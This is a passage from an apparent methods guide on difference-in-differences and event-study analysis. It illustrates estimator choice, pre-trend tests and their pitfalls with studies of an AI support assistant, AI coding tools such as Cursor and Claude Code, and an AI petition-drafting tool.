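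When an agent with access left, a new agent took over the licence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe 1,636 agents after they got the assistant but only 1,340 before, so at least 296 have no earlier record. No method can measure how these agents changed after getting access. The ordinary regression still uses them as already-treated controls, whereas the three repaired methods have to leave them out.

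The main estimate, the 15% gain described earlier, comes from the ordinary regression (it was nearly 14% in the 2023 working paper). The gain came from speed, as chats became 3.7 minutes shorter and agents handled 0.37 more of them an hour. Neither the share of problems solved nor customer satisfaction changed significantly.

An appendix compares five estimators. The last column below divides each estimate by the average of 1.97 resolved chats an hour before access.

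| Estimator | Extra chats resolved per hour | 95% confidence interval | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.296 | 0.233 to 0.360 | 15% |
| Group-time effects | 0.489 | 0.374 to 0.605 | 25% |
| Cohort-weighted event study | 0.521 | 0.337 to 0.705 | 26% |
| Imputation | 0.576 | 0.438 to 0.714 | 29% |
| de Chaisemartin–D'Haultfœuille | 0.219 | 0.137 to 0.302 | 11% |

All five results are clearly above zero, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call them similar, but the largest is 2.6 times the smallest, and the three repaired methods give gains 65% to 95% larger than the ordinary regression. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) states that the estimator in the last row captures only the effect in the first period of access, which probably explains its low figure.

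Forbidden comparisons could explain why the ordinary regression gives a lower estimate than the three repaired methods, since they pull the estimate down when effects grow over time. But the month-by-month estimates show a large gain in the first month, slightly more in the second and little change afterwards, which limits how large this bias could be. The methods also differ in how they weight cohorts and adjust for experience. The headline figure of 15% may be too low, but we can't tell from the table why the estimates differ.

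### Results by experience

The gain depended heavily on how long agents had been in the job when they got the assistant. Agents in their first month resolved 0.71 more chats an hour. The gain was 0.39 for agents with one or two months' experience, 0.36 for three to six months and 0.34 for seven to twelve. Agents with more than a year's experience gained 0.03, which is not distinguishable from zero.

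New agents improve quickly without AI, so these estimates depend on how well the regression accounts for ordinary learning. The note to the paper's figure lists a control for months of experience, but the table with the same estimates does not. If the regression omitted this control, some of the gain among new agents would be learning that would have happened anyway.

In the raw averages, agents who never got the assistant started at about 1.8 resolved chats an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Agents who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months. A third group got it in their fifth month. Until then they had improved at the same rate as agents who never got it, and afterwards they improved faster. The matching rates before access support parallel trends for that group, though not for agents who got access at other times.

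### Were the chosen agents already improving?

All these estimates would be biased if managers chose agents who were already improving faster than their colleagues.

Weekly estimates of chat duration give some reason for concern. They measure how much longer agents' chats were in earlier weeks than in the last week before access, adjusted for calendar month and experience. In the main version, none of the nine differences, for the second to tenth weeks before access, is significant at the 5% level, and the largest is 0.9 minutes. Duration then falls by 4.1 minutes in the week of access.

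Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a second version to see whether agents had learned from the assistant. It uses the same chats from before access, but includes chats from after access only if they took place while the AI system was down. In this version, chats nine and ten weeks before access were 2.1 minutes longer than chats in the last week before access, and seven of the nine differences are significant at the 1% level.

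The choice of later chats should not affect the estimates for earlier weeks, but it can here because the regression also uses those chats to estimate the month and experience constants. Effects after access can therefore distort the estimates before it, as Sun and Abraham warned. The outage version contains very few chats by agents who already had access, so it is close to the test that Borusyak and colleagues recommend, which uses only observations without the product. Its estimates suggest that agents were speeding up before they got the assistant. A gradual change of about 0.2 minutes a week could not produce a sudden drop of 4.1 minutes, but it could inflate the estimated effect in later months.

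Suppose the chosen agents' resolved chats per hour were rising by 0.05 a month more than the controls', and would have continued to do so without access. The group-time estimate would then be 0.05 too high in the first month of access and 0.25 too high in the fifth, or 0.15 too high on average. With five earlier months of data, the baseline for imputation would be centred two months further back, so its average would be 0.25 too high. Imputation does give the higher estimate in this study, as we would expect from such a drift, but chance or the different adjustments for experience could also explain the gap.

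A drift could explain the whole group-time estimate of 0.489 only if the chosen agents improved by about 0.16 chats an hour more than the controls each month. Agents without the assistant typically improved by about 0.08 a month, so the chosen agents would have had to improve by about 0.24, three times as fast. That seems unlikely, and a steady drift wouldn't explain why most of the gain appeared in the first month. A smaller drift could still account for a substantial part of the estimate.

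To remove the effect of managers' choices of agents within a team, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date when anyone on an agent's team first got access as an instrument for the agent's own date. If managers had favoured improving agents, using the instrument should have lowered the estimate, but the estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.55. The check does not rule out that improving teams got access first.

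The August 2020 pilot randomly assigned the assistant to about half of its roughly 50 agents. The researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared its 22 treated agents with all agents who did not yet have the assistant. They estimated a gain of 0.20 chats an hour, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.37. This agrees with the main result, but without the original control group, this comparison too depends on parallel trends rather than randomisation.

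## How to read an event-study plot

An event-study plot shows how the gap between the treated and control groups changed, period by period, before and after a rollout. Readers can use the points after the rollout to see how the effect develops, and the points before it to help judge whether a difference in trends could explain the result (Roth 2024, *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*).

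When everyone in the treated group gets the product at the same time, the regression behind the plot is:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \sum_{k \neq 0} \beta_k \, D_i \, 1[t = k] + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The term $1[t = k]$ equals 1 in period $k$ and 0 in all others. The equation therefore has a separate coefficient for each period except period 0, which is the reference period. Each coefficient is the gap between the groups' averages in period $k$ minus the gap in period 0:

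$$\hat{\beta}_k = (\bar{Y}_{T,k} - \bar{Y}_{C,k}) - (\bar{Y}_{T,0} - \bar{Y}_{C,0})$$

Here $T$ is the treated group and $C$ the control group. Suppose we have a few more periods of data on the two support teams from the first example:

| Period | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team with the assistant | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Team without it | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
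| Gap | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Event-study coefficient | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

The plot shows the last row. Each coefficient measures the total change in the gap since period 0, so coefficients of 0.4 in period 1 and 0.5 in period 2 mean the gap grew by only 0.1 between them. A steady difference in trends also accumulates from period to period.

Points that climb steadily from −0.2 through 0 to 0.2 suggest that the treated group's outcome was already rising relative to the control group's and that the product had no effect. A jump or a change of slope at the rollout is stronger evidence of an effect, because a smooth drift would not produce either. But an unrelated event in period 1 could also cause a jump, and an effect that builds slowly can look just like a drift.

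### The reference period and anticipation

Period 0 is the reference period, so its coefficient is zero by definition and has no error bar. A fluke in that period moves every other point. If the treated team happened to do 0.1 worse than usual in period 0, all the other coefficients are 0.1 too high. Choosing a different reference period moves the whole plot up or down without changing its shape. Some researchers instead set the average of the earlier coefficients to zero. The height of those points then carries no information, so only their slope and how far the later points are above them matter.

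Anticipation produces a recognisable pattern in the plot. In the earlier example, training lowers the treated team's average by 0.1 in period 0. With period 0 as the reference, the points before it form a level line at 0.1. Using period −1 as the reference instead puts those points at zero, shows a dip in period 0 and gives the correct effects afterwards.

We can't tell from the plot what caused the dip. Managers might have given the assistant to a team because it was having a bad month. Period −1 is still the better reference if the team would have recovered without the assistant, but period 0 is better if the dip would have lasted.

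### What the error bars cover

Most plots show a pointwise interval for each coefficient, which has a 95% chance of containing that coefficient's true value. But readers usually look at all the points at once. With ten coefficients whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses its coefficient's true value is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. So readers who search the earlier periods for a point that differs from zero will often find one by chance.

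A simultaneous confidence band has a 95% chance of containing all the true values together. The usual version, the sup-t band, multiplies every standard error by the same number, which is larger than the 1.96 of a pointwise interval. Researchers can find this number by simulation, the approach in *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025):

1. Draw a random set of coefficients, using the estimated standard errors and the correlations between them.
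2. Record the largest distance between any drawn coefficient and its estimate, measured in standard errors.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the value that 95% of the recorded distances fall below.

The sup-t band's multiplier is 2.80 for ten independent coefficients. It is smaller when the coefficients are correlated, as they usually are in an event study because they all share period 0. The best-known alternative, the Bonferroni correction, splits the 5% error rate equally among the coefficients. *A Pairwise Differencing Distribution Regression Approach for Network Models* (2026) explains that the Bonferroni multiplier is never smaller than the sup-t band's.

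A pointwise interval suits a question about one period chosen in advance, such as the effect after six months, while a simultaneous band suits claims about the whole path. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) shows both on the same plot. With either kind, wide intervals around the pre-deployment estimates can contain zero and still be consistent with a substantial drift.

### Pooled end periods and changing cohorts

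The data often cover more periods than the plot shows. Researchers may give all the distant periods, such as the seventh after the rollout and every later one, a single coefficient. This assumes the effect stays constant from then on. Leaving those periods without a coefficient is worse, according to *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, because it amounts to assuming the effect has disappeared. A pooled point at the end of a plot can differ from its neighbours just because it averages many periods.

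When cohorts get the product at different dates, some points on the plot don't include every cohort. Suppose a company's records run from January to December. One team gets an assistant in March and gains 0.6 chats an hour from then on. Another team of the same size gets it in October and gains 0.2. The plot shows an effect of 0.4 for the first three months with the assistant and 0.6 from the fourth, because the October team has no fourth month in the data. The effect seems to grow, although neither team's gain changed.

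Roth suggests plotting each cohort's average outcome separately to check for this. Researchers can also limit the plot to units they observe for a minimum number of periods, such as three, both before and after the rollout.

### How some estimators create a false break

The newer methods for staggered rollouts estimate effects reliably when parallel trends holds. But the standard software for some of them calculates the points before the rollout differently from the points after it, which can make a steady drift look like an effect.

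Roth showed this with simulated data on 100 units, half of which get a product in period 1. The product has no effect, but the treated group's outcome rises by 0.5 more than the control group's in every period from −15 to 10. The table gives the coefficients his formulas imply, without random noise.

| Period | −14 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary event study | −7 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
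| Callaway and Sant'Anna, default in R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Imputation, default in Stata | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 8.75 |

The ordinary event study gives a straight line, which correctly suggests a drift. The Callaway and Sant'Anna software compares each pre-rollout period with the one just before it, so the same drift gives 0.5 every time. It compares post-rollout periods with period 0, so those points climb. The plot is therefore flat until the rollout and then turns upwards, as it would if the product worked. The imputation software compares pre-rollout periods with the first period in the data, and post-rollout periods with the average of all pre-rollout periods, so its plot drops suddenly at the rollout.

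For the Callaway and Sant'Anna method, the remedy is to set `base_period = "universal"` in the R package `did`, which compares every period with period 0. However, the default compares consecutive periods, which can make anticipation easier to spot. For imputation, Roth suggests using the average of the earlier periods as the reference throughout, or putting the two sets of points on separate plots.

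Two other imputation packages, `fect` and `did2s`, shrink the pre-rollout points towards zero because they compare each pre-rollout outcome with a prediction partly fitted to that outcome. With a single rollout date, the shrinkage factor is the untreated share of the sample. If 90% of units get the product, a drift before the rollout appears at a tenth of its actual size.

### Reading a plot: Cursor on GitHub

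*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It compared 806 open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using it. Its main estimates come from the imputation method. Its event-study plot covers periods −5 to −1 and 1 to 7, where period 1 is the month of adoption.

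The table gives the average change over all months after adoption. The last column shows their results from the Callaway and Sant'Anna method.

| Outcome | Imputation | 95% confidence interval | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | +4% to +58% | +53.6% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6% | −6% to +12% | −0.7% |
| Warnings from code-checking software | +30.3% | +18% to +44% | −10.5% |
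| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% | −3.8% |

The plot mainly adds timing, which the averages don't show. Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Commits rose 55% in the first month and 14% in the second, but showed no clear change on average. A brief increase can also produce a sizeable average. If lines added quadrupled for one month and then returned to normal for six, the average change in logs would correspond to a 22% gain.

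Warnings and complexity stayed higher for the rest of the plot. But both are totals for all of a project's code, whereas commits and lines added are counted separately each month. One month of heavy coding can raise the totals permanently, even if the developers then stop using Cursor.

The results for warnings and complexity also depend on the estimator, as the last column shows. He and colleagues point out that many cohorts contain fewer than 100 projects, which makes the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimates noisy. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the upper ends of that method's 95% intervals, about +14% for warnings and +20% for complexity, are well below the imputation estimates.

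The imputation estimates also adjust for each project's size, number of contributors and other characteristics in the same month, all of which Cursor could have changed, while the other method adjusts only for characteristics from before adoption. He et al. advise caution about the quality results. The increase in lines added is better supported because it appeared with every estimator they tried.

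#### Dating adoption by a configuration file

He et al. dated adoption from the first commit of a Cursor configuration file, which holds a project's instructions for the AI. This makes adoption visible in public data, but developers can use Cursor without such a file, so some control projects may be using it and some adopters may have started before that commit.

The file also ties the adoption date to activity, because adding it is a commit. Every adopting project was therefore active in period 1, while a control project could have been idle, and this explains some of the first-month jump. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applies a similar design to more autonomous coding agents. It dates adoption from an agent's first pull request (a set of changes submitted for review), so any count of pull requests in the adoption month has the same problem.

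*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how large such bursts can be by studying tools without AI. Commits rose by 137% relative to controls in the first week after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, and by 413% in the first week after developers began using Docker, a tool for packaging software. Both bursts occurred even though the control developers had also been active on the matching date, and both faded within about five weeks. The controls for the Cursor projects did not have to be active on the matching date, so the bias there could be larger.

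He et al. suggest instead that the gain is short-lived because developers try Cursor enthusiastically, become frustrated and give up. The plot would look much the same under either explanation. When they kept only months with at least ten commits, the pattern was weaker but still present, but this check selects months by an outcome that Cursor may have affected.

#### Leaving out the month before adoption

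The plot has no point for period 0. He et al. excluded that month from their check for earlier differences because a developer may try Cursor before committing a configuration file. This is a sensible precaution against anticipation, but it also removes the month most likely to show that activity was already rising as developers prepared for a busy period.

The imputation method still counts the month as untreated when predicting what would have happened without Cursor. If some developers were already producing more code with Cursor that month, the prediction is too high and the estimated gain slightly too low.

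The plot also combines two kinds of points, a practice Roth warns about. The earlier points come from a separate regression on months without Cursor, and the later ones are differences between actual and predicted outcomes. The size of the break at adoption therefore needs careful interpretation. But a steady drift could not explain a jump in lines added that vanished two months later, because the drift would have kept growing. It could more easily explain part of a lasting rise in warnings or complexity.

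#### Matching on six months of past activity

To choose controls, He and colleagues estimated each project's chance of adopting Cursor from its age, its monthly activity over the previous six months and its earlier history. They then matched each adopter with three projects that had a similar estimated chance and the same main programming language. Some projects served as a control more than once.

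All the earlier points on the plot fall within those six months. The researchers picked the controls partly because their activity had followed a similar path, so level points are weaker evidence about what would have happened next than they would be without that selection. All five outcomes in the study passed a formal test for earlier differences, but that test has the same limitation.

The points still provide some evidence, because the matching used measures such as issues, pull requests and stars (users' bookmarks) rather than the outcomes in the table. Level points for warnings and complexity are therefore better evidence than level points for overall activity would be. Data from earlier months not used in the matching would be better still.

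Matching also left some differences. At adoption, the Cursor projects were younger, averaging 496 days old against 681 for the comparison projects, and had about four times as many recorded events. These gaps are small compared with how much projects vary, but young and busy projects may grow differently.

### Two larger studies of coding tools

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Its data cover about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms are customers of Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams.

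They argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and pilots take, and that these delays have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. This is plausible, but a firm that is about to expand could hurry its approvals. It would have much more trouble changing the contract-review dates that Raymond and Dillon used, because those predate Copilot. Records from 2021 onwards let researchers compare firms' trends years before they adopted coding agents, whereas the Cursor plot goes back only a few months.

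Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier and had a similar record over the previous 12 weeks. Controls from the previous year are less likely to be using the same AI tools undetected. But anything else that made the later year different, such as a wider change in how people use GitHub, could be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

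In their plots, the researchers set the average of the pre-adoption points to zero and leave out the first week after adoption, because its spike would make the other points hard to read. The pre-adoption points are level for every outcome. Matching partly explains this for commits, but the researchers did not match on lines of code, pull requests or releases, so level points are more informative about parallel trends for those outcomes.

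For agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, commits were up by 115%, 90% and 109% in three successive ten-week periods. The recovery in the last period could reflect a change in who was being measured, because developers who adopted in December 2025 had not reached that period when the data ended. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release. This group's gains also rose late in the year, when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Because the group was fixed, a change in who was being measured cannot explain this rise.

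The table compares the three studies. The figures from Demirer and colleagues are for the last ten-week stretch.

| Study | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Finished output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Cursor | +28.6% | No clear change | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Chen and Stratton, coding agents | +30% | +20% | +23% | No significant change in completed tasks or projects |
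| Demirer and colleagues, agents working alongside developers | +741% | +109% | +65% | Releases +20% |

The last two rows differ so much partly because the studies average different things. Chen and Stratton measure the effect of a firm's adoption, averaged over engineers that include those who rarely use the tool. Demirer and colleagues study individuals who used it and average each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

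Both studies find a smaller gain in finished software than in code written. Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished output after firms adopted agents. They attribute the gap to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Demirer and colleagues also conclude that human work later in the process limits output.

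The estimate for releases is the least secure of those in the last row. It leaves out most developers because it includes only those with at least one release before adoption. On the plot, releases rise gradually instead of jumping when developers adopt an agent. Demirer and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the time it takes to turn code into a release, but a slow divergence between the groups unrelated to the agent would look similar. The estimates also vary by tool, from +29% for Claude Code to roughly zero for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex.

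## What pre-trend tests can and cannot establish

Pre-trend tests check whether the treated and control groups were already changing at different rates before the rollout. They are more exact than judging an event-study plot by eye, but researchers often treat a passed test as stronger evidence than it is. A test can miss a drift large enough to explain a study's whole result. It also covers only the periods before the rollout, while the estimate depends on what would have happened afterwards without it.

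### Joint, slope and placebo tests

A joint test checks whether all the earlier event-study coefficients could be zero. Let $\hat{\beta}_{pre}$ be the list of $K$ earlier coefficients and $\hat{\Sigma}$ the table of their estimated variances and covariances. The test statistic is:

$$W = \hat{\beta}_{pre}' \, \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} \, \hat{\beta}_{pre}$$

If the coefficients are independent, $W$ is the sum of their squared distances from zero, measured in standard errors. Suppose there are three, each 1.7 standard errors from zero. None is significant alone, but $W$ is 3 × 1.7² = 8.67. This exceeds the 5% cut-off of 7.81 for three coefficients, so the joint test rejects. Real event-study coefficients are correlated, and $\hat{\Sigma}$ adjusts for that.

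A slope test fits a straight line through the earlier coefficients and checks whether its slope is zero. It usually detects a steady drift more easily than a joint test does, because it is designed for only that pattern. But it can miss a dip that later recovered. For example, gaps of 0, −0.3, −0.3 and 0 in four successive periods have a slope of exactly zero.

A placebo test uses a made-up rollout date and only the data from before the real one. If a company released an assistant in October 2023, researchers could pretend it did so in October 2022 and estimate the "effect" over the following months. Nobody had the assistant then, so an estimate too large to be chance suggests that the groups were on different trends. Using the same calendar month helps catch seasonal differences. The test also works better when the periods it compares are as far apart as those in the real study, because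 the groups then have as much time to diverge.

### From "no difference before" to "no difference after"

The usual argument from a passed test to a causal effect has five steps:

1. The groups' earlier changes did not differ significantly.
2. The true difference between those changes was therefore zero, or too small to matter.
3. The coming rollout had not yet affected anyone, so the earlier coefficients measure only the differential trend.
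4. Without the product, the differential trend would have stayed just as small after the rollout.
5. The later coefficients therefore measure the product's effect.

If the data are noisy, it is a mistake to infer that a pre-trend is too small to matter just because it is not statistically significant. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* calls this inference an "argument from ignorance". More data or a different kind of test can fix the problem.

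Anticipation can hide a drift even in perfect data. Suppose a support team's chats per hour are rising by 0.1 a period more than the control team's, and training for a new assistant lowers the team's average by 0.1 in period 0, the baseline. The drift makes the coefficient for period −1 equal to −0.1, but the training adds 0.1, so the coefficient is zero and the team passes the pre-trend test. The estimate for period 1 is still 0.2 too high, because the drift and the lowered baseline each add 0.1.

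No test can check the fourth step, which concerns what the treated group would have done after adoption if it had not had the product. A merchant who adopts an AI tool in the month their business starts to expand could pass any test of past sales. A team that lost a large customer in period −2 could fail the test even if, without the product, it would have moved in parallel with the control team from period 0 onwards. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) concludes that passing is neither sufficient nor necessary for a study to identify the effect, and that a more powerful test would not change this.

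A pre-trend test can still provide evidence when researchers have a separate reason to expect parallel trends. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, describe such a test as an attempt at falsification. If firms adopt coding agents at different times only because legal approval takes longer at some of them, their output should have moved in parallel before adoption. A large difference in their earlier trends would count against that explanation. Without such an explanation, there is little reason to expect trends that were parallel before adoption to remain so. The guide to the did package treats a pre-test as one piece of evidence about a design's credibility, and Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, call such testing "usually a good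 idea—but not always".

### How large a drift can escape detection

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Suppose the treated group's outcome rises by 0.02 a period more than the control group's, and a study has a single earlier coefficient, for period −1, with a standard error of 0.02. The coefficient is −0.02 on average, one standard error below zero, but the test rejects only when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors away. If $Z$ is a standard normal variable, the chance of that is:

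$$P(Z < -0.96) + P(Z > 2.96) = 0.169 + 0.002 \approx 17\%$$

The same calculation for other drifts gives:

| Drift per period | Chance that the test detects it | Bias in period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 17% | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 52% | 0.20 |
| 0.06 | 85% | 0.30 |

The pre-trend test usually misses a drift of 0.02 per period, which adds 0.10 to the estimate by period 5. If the coefficient for that period has a standard error of 0.04, a study of a product with no effect would find a statistically significant effect 71% of the time.

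Roth and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a study that has one coefficient from before the product's launch and one from after, estimated with equal precision. If the product has no effect and the treated and comparison groups drift apart at a steady rate, both coefficients are expected to be equally far from zero, so they are equally likely to be significant. A drift that the pre-trend test detects half the time therefore also produces a falsely significant effect half the time, rather than the intended 5%.

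Pre-trend tests miss drift less often in large samples, but they still miss it. In *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, Ghose Chowdhury (2026) simulated data like those in studies of digital platforms. With 1,000 units, a joint test detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period in 63% of runs. Over five periods, that drift would add up to 0.25 standard deviations, about as much as Ghose Chowdhury expects from a real change to a platform's pricing or matching rules. When there was no drift, the test wrongly rejected parallel pre-trends in only 3–4% of runs.

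#### Why longer earlier periods help

A steady drift has more time to build up in a longer record. In the example, the coefficient for period −5 would be −0.10 on average instead of −0.02. Its standard error would probably be larger too. If random changes in the gap are independent from one period to the next, the standard error would be 0.02 × √5 = 0.045, and the coefficient would be significant 61% of the time instead of 17%.

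Adding earlier periods helps only if the drift was already present in them. Roth, in *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), gives the example of a study of COVID-19 cases, for which data from before 2019 would reveal very little. Similarly, a merchant's sales from three years ago would not help if the merchant adopted an AI tool because of a new product line. The shape of the drift also matters, because a drift that speeds up may be tiny before the rollout and large afterwards. One that slows down is easier to detect and causes less bias later.

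#### Power in published studies

Roth also measured how much drift the pre-trend tests in published economics papers could miss. He found 70 papers with an event-study plot in three leading journals from 2014 to mid-2018. Most did not provide the data needed to reproduce the plot, and after other exclusions he analysed 12.

All 12 papers showed a separate confidence interval for each period. Five discussed whether individual pre-treatment coefficients were significant, and only one reported a joint test. None stated how large a drift its data could rule out. Three had at least one significant pre-treatment coefficient, so a failed test did not always prevent publication.

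For each paper, Roth kept the original number of periods and the original standard errors, and calculated how steep a steady drift would have to be for the study to detect it 80% of the time, meaning that at least one pre-treatment coefficient would be significant. A drift that steep would often cause a bias about as large as the paper's estimated effect, and sometimes larger. In several cases, the 95% confidence interval would have missed the true effect more than half the time.

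These 12 papers may not be typical, because if journals prefer studies without visible pre-trends, they will tend to publish the ones whose tests were too weak to find any. Roth's calculations also assume that the treated and comparison groups drift apart at a steady rate. But researchers can use his software to run the same calculation on their own data and report how much bias their test could have missed.

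That figure is more useful than simply reporting that the test passed, and it also helps when the test fails. A company with millions of users might find a highly statistically significant drift of 0.001 per period, which would bias the estimate for period 5 by only 0.005.

### When passing the test makes the bias worse

When researchers keep only the designs that pass a pre-trend test, they select partly for quality and partly by chance. If the groups' trends really differ, a study passes partly because random errors hid the difference, and those errors can also affect the estimate after the rollout. Economists call the resulting distortion pre-test bias.

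The shared reference period is one cause. Suppose the treated group is drifting upwards, so the true coefficient for period −1 is negative. If the treated group's outcome is unusually low in period 0, the reference period, all the other coefficients rise. This moves the period −1 coefficient towards zero, so the study is more likely to pass the pre-trend test, but it also adds to the bias after the rollout.

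With the drift of 0.04 from the table, the average bias in period 1 is 0.040. If the random errors are equally large and independent in each period, the average bias among samples that pass the pre-trend test is 0.048, about a fifth more. In Roth's review, for drifts that the test would detect half the time, keeping only the samples that passed raised the bias by up to 103% for the first period and up to 48% for the average over all later periods. This selection increased the bias in 10 of the 12 papers for the average effect and in nine for the first period.

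Roth (2018), in *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?*, shows that keeping only results that pass a pre-trend test adds no bias if the earlier trends were parallel. If they were not, this selection can raise or lower the bias. It always raises the bias when the gap between the groups keeps moving in one direction and the random errors have the same variance in every period.

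In Ghose Chowdhury's simulations of a product that did nothing, with a drift of 0.10 standard deviations per period, 71.7% of all runs found a significant effect. Among runs that passed the joint test, the rate fell to 24.9%, still about five times the intended 5%. Selecting runs that passed the test need not explain all of these errors, because drift that the test misses still biases the estimate.

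The same trade-off applies when journals require flat pre-trends. Roth shows that this requirement can reduce bias in published work by keeping out badly flawed studies, or increase it by favouring flawed studies whose pre-trends look flat by chance.

### Tests that require evidence of similar trends

An ordinary pre-trend test starts by assuming that the trends are equal, so noisy data make a study more likely to pass. Mikhaeil and Harshaw describe two proposals, by Bilinski and Hatfield and by Dette and Schumann, for equivalence tests, which start by assuming that the difference in trends is too large to ignore. Researchers then need enough evidence to reject that assumption.

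The researcher first chooses the largest drift that would be harmless. In the simplest version, a study passes at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the pre-treatment drift lies between minus and plus that limit. Suppose a bias of up to 0.10 in period 5 would not change the conclusion, which allows a drift of up to 0.02 a period. With a standard error of 0.02, the 90% interval extends 0.033 either side of the estimate, so the study cannot pass even if its estimated drift is zero. With a standard error of 0.005, the interval extends 0.008 either side, so any estimate between −0.012 and 0.012 would pass.

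*Making Event Study Plots Honest* puts this test on the plot as a shaded reference band around zero, which shows how much drift the researcher is willing to tolerate. The study passes if a 90% simultaneous confidence band lies inside the reference band throughout the periods before the rollout. An effect after the rollout then counts as significant only where a 95% simultaneous band lies wholly outside the reference band.

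Equivalence tests address the problem of low power, but researchers must choose how large a difference in trends to allow, and a generous limit makes the test easy to pass. They should therefore set the limit before seeing the results. Even a convincing pass shows only that the trends were close before the rollout.

### Confidence intervals that remain valid after a passed test

Mikhaeil and Harshaw propose a test together with a confidence interval that allows for both the earlier differences and the fact that the study passed. They start from the steps in the differential trend, meaning how much the gap between the groups changes from one period to the next without the product. They summarise the sizes of these steps in one number, $S$, which can be the largest step or an average. The researcher chooses a limit $c$, and the method assumes:

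$$\text{If } S_{pre} \le c, \text{ then } S_{post} \le S_{pre}$$

Mikhaeil and Harshaw assume that if the earlier steps were acceptably small, the later ones would have been no larger. They call this assumption conditional extrapolation. If the earlier steps were too large, the assumption places no limit on the later ones, and the method gives no interval.

A study passes if its estimated $S_{pre}$ is below $c$. The interval is then:

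$$\text{estimate} \pm \left( \kappa \, \hat{S}_{pre} + \text{margin for sampling error} \right)$$

$\kappa$ reflects how much a series of such steps could bias the average estimate. Suppose the largest earlier step was 0.02 and there are five later periods. The bias could then reach 0.02 in period 1, rising by 0.02 each period to 0.10 in period 5. The average is 0.06, three times the largest step, so $\kappa$ is 3. If the estimated effect is 0.40 and the sampling margin is 0.10, adding the possible bias to the margin gives an interval from 0.24 to 0.56. The sampling margin is wider than usual because it also covers the uncertainty in $\hat{S}_{pre}$.

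In large samples, this interval contains the true effect in at least 95% of studies that pass, provided that the assumption holds and the true $S_{pre}$ is clearly below the limit. Near the limit, passing depends on chance, and the guarantee no longer applies. In simulations with 100 people per group and period, the new intervals contained the true effect as often as intended when the earlier steps were within the limit, while conventional intervals did so too rarely. When the earlier steps exceeded the limit and the later ones were ten times as large, neither kind was reliable.

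Mikhaeil and Harshaw applied the method to a 2009 pilot in Vietnam that abolished some local councils. Two outcomes (access to tap water, and educational and cultural programmes) passed the test, and their intervals included zero. For a third, the presence of agricultural centres, trends before the pilot differed so much that the method gave no result.

The extra assumption, like parallel trends itself, cannot be checked. It fails for the merchant who starts expanding in the month of adoption, because the steps before adoption are small and the next one is large. Mikhaeil and Harshaw therefore also let the later steps be a multiple of the earlier ones, and find the largest multiple at which the interval still excludes zero. HonestDiD uses similar limits but does not require a study to pass a test first.

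### Choosing a control country because its past matched

In 2023 the petition site Change.org released a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada all had it from 2 October, after six months of trials, but users in Australia did not get it until late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses the eleven weeks in between to estimate the tool's effect, comparing them with the 65 weeks before the trials began.

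Access made petitions longer and their language more complex, but did not seem to help them attract support. The table shows the intervals under two ways of clustering the standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, clustered by month | 95% interval, clustered by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | +53.6 words | 47.1 to 60.2 | 39.0 to 68.2 |
| Median reading grade level | +1.49 | 1.14 to 1.83 | 1.28 to 1.69 |
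| Share with a comment within 30 days | −2.5 points | −6.4 to 1.3 | −8.3 to 3.3 |
| Share with at least 10 signatures | −5.3 points | Below zero (p = 0.001) | −11.6 to 0.95 |

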